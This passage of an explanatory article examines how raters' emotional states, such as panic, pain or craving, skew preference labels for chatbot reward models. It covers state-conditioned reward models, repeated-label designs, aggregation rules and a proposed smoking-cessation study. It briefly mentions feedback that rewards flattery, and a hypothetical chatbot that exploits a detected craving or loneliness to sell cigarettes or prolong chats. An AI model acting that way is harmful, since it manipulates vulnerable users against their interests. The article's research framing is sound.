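| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Adds judgments from users in real situations, some of them in hot states | Rewards agreement and flattery; only some users rate |
| Engagement data | Adds reactions from people who would never fill in a survey | Rewards whatever provokes a response, including anger |
| Prompts triggered by real events | Adds judgments shaped by integral fear, pain or craving | Misses the worst moments; favours immediate relief over later interests |
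| Film clips | Isolates the effect of a mild emotion | Emotion is mostly incidental and fades; participants guess the purpose |
| Cold water or threat of shock | Adds real pain or fear under controlled conditions | Volunteers may choose replies that end the task sooner; people at risk are excluded |
| Immersive simulation | Adds fear that is relevant to the task, with a measurable outcome | Participants know they are safe; most pain, craving and grief is out of reach |
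| Physiological signals | Adds reactions from people who can't or don't answer | Rewards soothing replies even when an alarming one is needed |
| Language models in a role | Adds many varied cases without distressing anyone | Repeats stereotypes, possibly those of calm writers |

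## Recording state instead of averaging over it

Adding labels from frightened people to a pool of labels from calm people still produces a single set of scores for both groups. Dataset builders can instead record each person's state with the label, learn what people want in each state, and decide openly whose judgment should count.

Accounting for annotators' emotional states takes four steps: recording the state, having the same people judge the same replies in both calm and hot states, training a reward model that takes the state as an input, and choosing a rule for combining the results. Researchers have tested parts of the third step, mostly with contexts other than emotion, but no known study has completed all four.

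### Recording the state

A vendor that asks raters about their state during a shift should record each drive or emotion separately instead of using a single "hot" box, because fear and anger can push judgments in opposite directions. Raters should also say whether the feeling comes from the message they are judging or from something else.

Researchers can start with an easier check on existing datasets. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for labels that drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. If the labels stay stable after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, the raters' state probably matters little in that dataset. Drift would be harder to interpret, since either boredom or distress could cause it.

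### The same person in both states

Suppose someone quitting smoking compares the same two replies twice. When calm, they choose the one that tells them to hold out, and during a craving they choose the one that suggests cutting down. The craving may have changed their preference, or their answers may vary from day to day anyway.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the second explanation is often plausible. One annotator in their data scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

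Removing inconsistent annotators doesn't solve the problem, because they also judge harm differently from the others. Annotators with above-average inconsistency rated prompts as about 13 points less harmful than the rest, so filtering out the most inconsistent ones flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm. Ghafouri and colleagues can't say how many of these annotators were inconsistent because their state had changed, and they leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

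Researchers can separate the two explanations by repeating the comparison within each state. If 15% of smokers change their answer between two calm sessions and 16% change it between a calm session and a craving, there is little sign that craving matters. If 35% change it between a calm session and a craving, but most give the same answer during two separate cravings, the preference probably does depend on the state. Half the participants should start with a calm session and half with a craving, in case they remember their first answer.

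Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous labels cannot settle such questions. An even split between two replies could mean that everyone answers at random, that half of the raters always prefer each reply, or that nobody has a preference and the form forced them to choose. A "no preference" option reveals the last case. Repeated labels from the same people separate the other two:

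lasting disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between people − disagreement within a person)

If everyone answers at random, two people disagree half the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers half the time, so the result is 0. If half the people always choose one reply and the other half always choose the other, two people still disagree half the time, but nobody contradicts themselves, so the result is 1.

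The formula would mislead researchers who ignored state. A person who always picks the full page when calm and the short reply in a panic would seem to answer at random if the researchers didn't know which state each answer came from. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data and did not study emotion.

A hot state could also make people careless without changing what they prefer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a model in which the rater's circumstances multiply the reward gap between two replies. If a calm rater has a gap of 2, they choose the better reply 88% of the time. If panic halves the gap, that falls to 73%. As long as the multiplier stays above zero, carelessness moves every preference towards an even split but never reverses one. If calm people preferred the page-long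 reply and panicking people preferred the short one, carelessness would not explain the reversal.

### Reward models that take state as an input

A state-conditioned reward model scores a reply based on both the message and the person's state. In the interview example, it would learn a gap of +0.41 for calm people and −2.2 for panicking people, instead of a single gap of +0.30, where positive values favour the frank correction.

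The closest early work concerned context in general. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, argued that many comparisons have no correct answer until someone specifies the context, such as whether a person with a medical question is a doctor. They showed that a reward model's error has an upper limit made up of two parts:

error in the gap ≤ error when given the true context + difference between the model's gaps for the true and the guessed context

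Suppose a user is panicking and their true gap is −2.2. The reward model would predict −1.8 if its input included the panic, but it treats the user as calm and predicts +0.4. Of the total error of 2.6, 2.2 comes from treating the user as calm, and the other 0.4 would remain even if the panic were recorded. Better labels from panicking people would reduce only that 0.4.

To test whether models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. In one example, two essays defend pineapple on pizza, and which is better depends on whether the user cares about nutrition or economics. On examples where the context was a short statement of what mattered, a small reward model chose correctly 51% of the time without the context and 87% of the time with it. After training on such examples, the small model reached 98.5%,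 compared with 90% for GPT-4 Turbo.

When GPT-4 guessed the likely context behind 1,000 real human votes, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 saw each person's choice before describing the context. That figure is inflated, since the description could give away the choice, but the gap suggests that asking users about their state could help more than inferring it.

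Models also sometimes ignored context. When Pitis and colleagues specified that they wanted bad examples and that poor responses should be rated higher, the trained model still matched the ordinary human votes 52% of the time. These are old models, and the experiments used written descriptions of goals instead of real emotional states.

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) used three reward models to score the same replies to 127 questions, with and without a description of the user. When the description was of an anxious, vulnerable user, one model's scores rose by 0.76 standard deviations, and the other two models' scores each fell by more than 1.

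The two models that lowered their scores for distressed users lowered them by almost the same amount for a driven, assertive user, so they may have reacted mainly to the presence of a user description. Harry and colleagues also scored only one reply per question. A reward model that lowers every reply's score equally still ranks the replies in the same order, so the test can't show whether the user's state changed which reply would score highest.

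Harry and colleagues argue that a reply should get the same score whatever the user's state, much as a teacher's grade shouldn't suffer because a student is anxious. They also want chatbots to adapt to the user, but a reward model that applied the same-score rule strictly could not be used to train them to do so, because it would score a full-page reply the same for calm and panicking users. A more workable rule is that a user's state may change which reply scores higher but should not raise or lower all the scores together.

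Even accurate state labels are of limited use if people in each state judge different messages. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave reward models the rater's aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness, as an input. When raters with each aim had labelled only one type of message, all three model designs scored just below 55% on unseen combinations of aim and message type, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose as the training data mixed these combinations more, and also when the model processed the text separately from the rater's aim.

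If only panicking people judge replies about panic and only calm people judge the rest, the model can't separate the effect of the rater's state from the effect of the topic. Researchers should therefore randomly assign the same messages to people in both states.

A state-conditioned model may not need many hot labels if the state changes only how much certain features matter. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) makes this assumption for robots. When a stove heats up, a person's concern for safety stays the same, but the robot's distance from the stove matters more. The method needed a tenth as many comparisons as other approaches in simulations, and 12 people used it successfully in a study. Panic might similarly make a reply's length matter more without changing how much its accuracy matters. If panic changes preferences in less orderly ways, this shortcut would fail.

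### When nobody recorded the state

Nobody can go back and ask the raters behind existing preference datasets how they felt at the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a partial remedy, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, that gives each reply a distribution of scores instead of a single number. Their method also estimates how much hidden context affects the comparisons.

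In the earlier example with three replies to a panicked message, the full-page reply was worth 6 to the 70% of people who were calm and 0 to the 30% who were not. Its average of 4.2 hides this split. A developer who saw a distribution with one peak near 6 and another near 0 could avoid replies that serve a large minority badly, but still wouldn't know who those people are. They might be panicking, or they might read slowly and dislike long replies at any time.

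Comparisons alone can't determine the distribution either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that when scores follow a bell curve, multiplying every average and spread by the same number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Two further judgments about each reply, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent, make it possible to recover both the averages and the spreads.

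Another approach is to look for groups of preferences in the labels. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores, and weights them according to the message. A group that favors short replies could then count for more when a message sounds panicked. But the groups may reflect lasting tastes instead of states, and the labels do not show which.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) separates lasting from passing wishes by keeping a long-term and a short-term record for each user. The method updates both based on the user's next message. A complaint or a repeated request counts against the last reply, and continuing without either counts in its favour. A user too distressed to object would therefore look satisfied.

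### Three rules for one decision

Once a developer knows what people want in each state, someone still has to decide what the chatbot should do. Suppose a patient is at home after an operation, and their doctor has prescribed a stronger painkiller to take if they want it. During the night, they ask a chatbot whether they should take it.

With the same invented numbers as in the earlier painkiller example, the relief is worth 10, but calm people expect it to be worth 6.8. People in pain value the relief correctly but give the next day's grogginess only half the weight it should have.

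One rule averages the two judgments, weighted by how many users are in each state. Another uses the calm judgment but replaces the calm estimate of relief with reports from people in pain. A third follows an instruction the patient gave in advance, which in this case was to refuse strong painkillers.

| Rule | Grogginess costs 8 | Grogginess costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 10% of users in pain | refuse | refuse |
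| Average, 80% of users in pain | take it | take it |
| Calm judgment with reports from people in pain | take it | refuse |
| Advance instruction to refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Informed choice | take it | refuse |

Averaging gives the same patient different advice depending on how many other users are in pain, which has nothing to do with whether the patient should take the tablet. Averaging makes most sense when the chatbot has no information about a user's state and has to send everyone the same reply. Even then, it counts a craving as much as pain.

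The informed calm judgment is right in both cases, but only because the example assumes that each state is accurate about one part of the decision. If people in pain exaggerated the relief and reported 16, the rule would recommend the tablet even when the harm from grogginess is 15. Calm people might also not fully believe the reports. If they raised their estimate of the relief only halfway toward the reported value, from 6.8 to 8.4, they would refuse the tablet when the harm from grogginess is 9, although the informed choice is to take it. Someone who values a clear head as much as Freud did may not want what the average patient wants.

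The advance instruction is the only rule that uses this patient's own decision, but they made that decision without knowing how bad the pain would be. The patient also needs a way to cancel the instruction. If they can cancel it with a single word while in pain, it hardly restrains them, but if they can't, the chatbot holds them to it even if it was a mistake. A condition set in advance, such as "unless the pain stays above 8 out of 10 for an hour", would help in cases the patient had foreseen.

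For pain, the informed calm judgment has the strongest case, because people in pain know something that calm people don't. An advance instruction is more convincing for a craving, since a smoker who has tried to quit before knows roughly what the craving will be like and has asked for help with it. Neither the judgment nor the instruction should override an urgent medical need, such as a symptom the patient did not know about when they gave the instruction.

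### Asking again days later

A developer could also ask users to rate the same exchange again after a few days. The second rating would show which judgments made in a hot state users still endorse, without asking them to predict their future feelings.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reports a small trial of the idea. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations with language models both immediately and later. Their trust ratings fell more often than they rose. Trust was the only measure with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and with several measures, one might reach significance by chance. Participants also said they had reconsidered replies after checking other models, websites or people, so their second ratings reflected new information as well as the passage of time.

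The way a reply appears on the screen can affect the second rating too. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analyses votes between pairs of chatbot answers, some freshly generated and some replayed from storage. The same text was 23 percentage points less likely to be tagged "complete", relative to the answer beside it, when it was replayed than when it was fresh. A user who sees an old reply again might therefore rate it lower even if their preference hasn't changed.

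Researchers can correct for the effects of delay, new information and presentation by following people who were calm both times. Suppose approval falls from 80% to 60% among people who first rated a reply while angry, and from 75% to 70% among people who were calm both times. The second group suggests that these effects account for about 5 points of the drop, which leaves 15 that may be due to the anger. This estimate assumes that the effects are the same size in both groups, and it doesn't show which of the two ratings was right.

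### A feasible test of the whole claim

Craving in people who are giving up smoking would be a practical state to study first. It comes and goes several times a day, so researchers don't need to induce it, and people can still use a phone while it lasts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose comparing ratings made under neutral conditions with ratings made under induced stress, but note that such studies would need ethical review because they could retraumatise raters.

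The first stage would measure the mix of states among raters at a data vendor and among users of a stop-smoking chatbot. In the second stage, smokers would compare replies both when calm and during cravings, and calm raters would try to predict which replies the smokers would choose during cravings.

The number of labels depends on the design. Suppose half of calm people choose the short reply and researchers want to detect a rise to 55%. A shift of this size changes the reward gap by 0.20, which would raise the odds of the short reply by about half at a penalty strength of 0.5. With separate groups of calm and craving people, the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level is:

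labels per state = 7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

That makes about 3,120 labels in total, each from a different person. If each person labelled 20 pairs instead, and the answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the researchers would need about 4,500 labels per state.

A paired design can need far fewer people because it compares each person's choices across states. Someone who prefers short replies in every state adds noise when the groups are separate but cancels out when researchers look only at changes. Suppose 10% of people switch to the short reply during a craving and 5% switch away from it. The shift is again 5 points, but about 470 people are enough, which gives 940 labels. Repeating the comparison once in each state, to measure ordinary inconsistency, would bring the total to 1,880 labels.

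The saving disappears if people answer almost at random. When half of them switch answers between sessions, the paired design needs about 1,570 people, as many as each of the separate groups. Some participants will drop out or ignore prompts during their worst cravings, so researchers would have to recruit more people than these figures.

In the third stage, the researchers would train reward models that differ only in their share of craving labels (0%, 10% or 40%), along with one that takes the state as an input. They would check how much the scores changed and train a chatbot with each model. In the last stage, they would randomly assign one of the chatbots to each person in a new group of smokers. They would have chosen the measure of success before collecting any labels, such as the number of smoke-free days in a month and whether people wanted the same help again.

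A negative result would be informative at any stage. If calm raters predict the smokers' choices well, labels from smokers can add little. If the chatbots behave differently but the smokers do equally well with all of them, the skew exists but makes no difference by the chosen measure. Either result would apply only to craving, so someone would have to repeat the work for pain, panic or grief.

### Privacy and exploitation

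A record of when someone was in pain, panicking or craving a drug is health information. Researchers can limit the privacy risk by storing broad categories, deleting exact times after matching the records to the labels, and keeping the records away from employers and vendors.

A chatbot that uses a state-conditioned model also needs to know the user's state during the conversation. It could ask, but some systems infer it instead. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a reward model that uses a person's recent chats to estimate how much empathy they currently need, on the grounds that people's own descriptions may be unreliable. This could help someone who doesn't realise how upset they are, but the system can then act on a judgment that the user never sees and can't correct.

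A company could also use its estimate of a user's state against the user. A shop's chatbot that detects a craving could offer cigarettes when the user is least able to refuse, and a companion app could recognise loneliness and prolong the conversation. The company wouldn't need to change the reward model to do this, only use the estimate for a different purpose. A company could reduce the risk by keeping the estimate out of advertising and pricing, discarding it after the conversation, and letting users see it or switch it off.

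Misjudging a user's state can harm them even when the company means well. A calm medical student who asks about panic attacks might receive three soothing lines because the system misclassified them as a patient. In some cases the chatbot doesn't need to infer the user's state. A reply that begins with the question about chest pain and a line on breathing, then offers the full page, would suit both the student and someone with numb hands and a racing heart.
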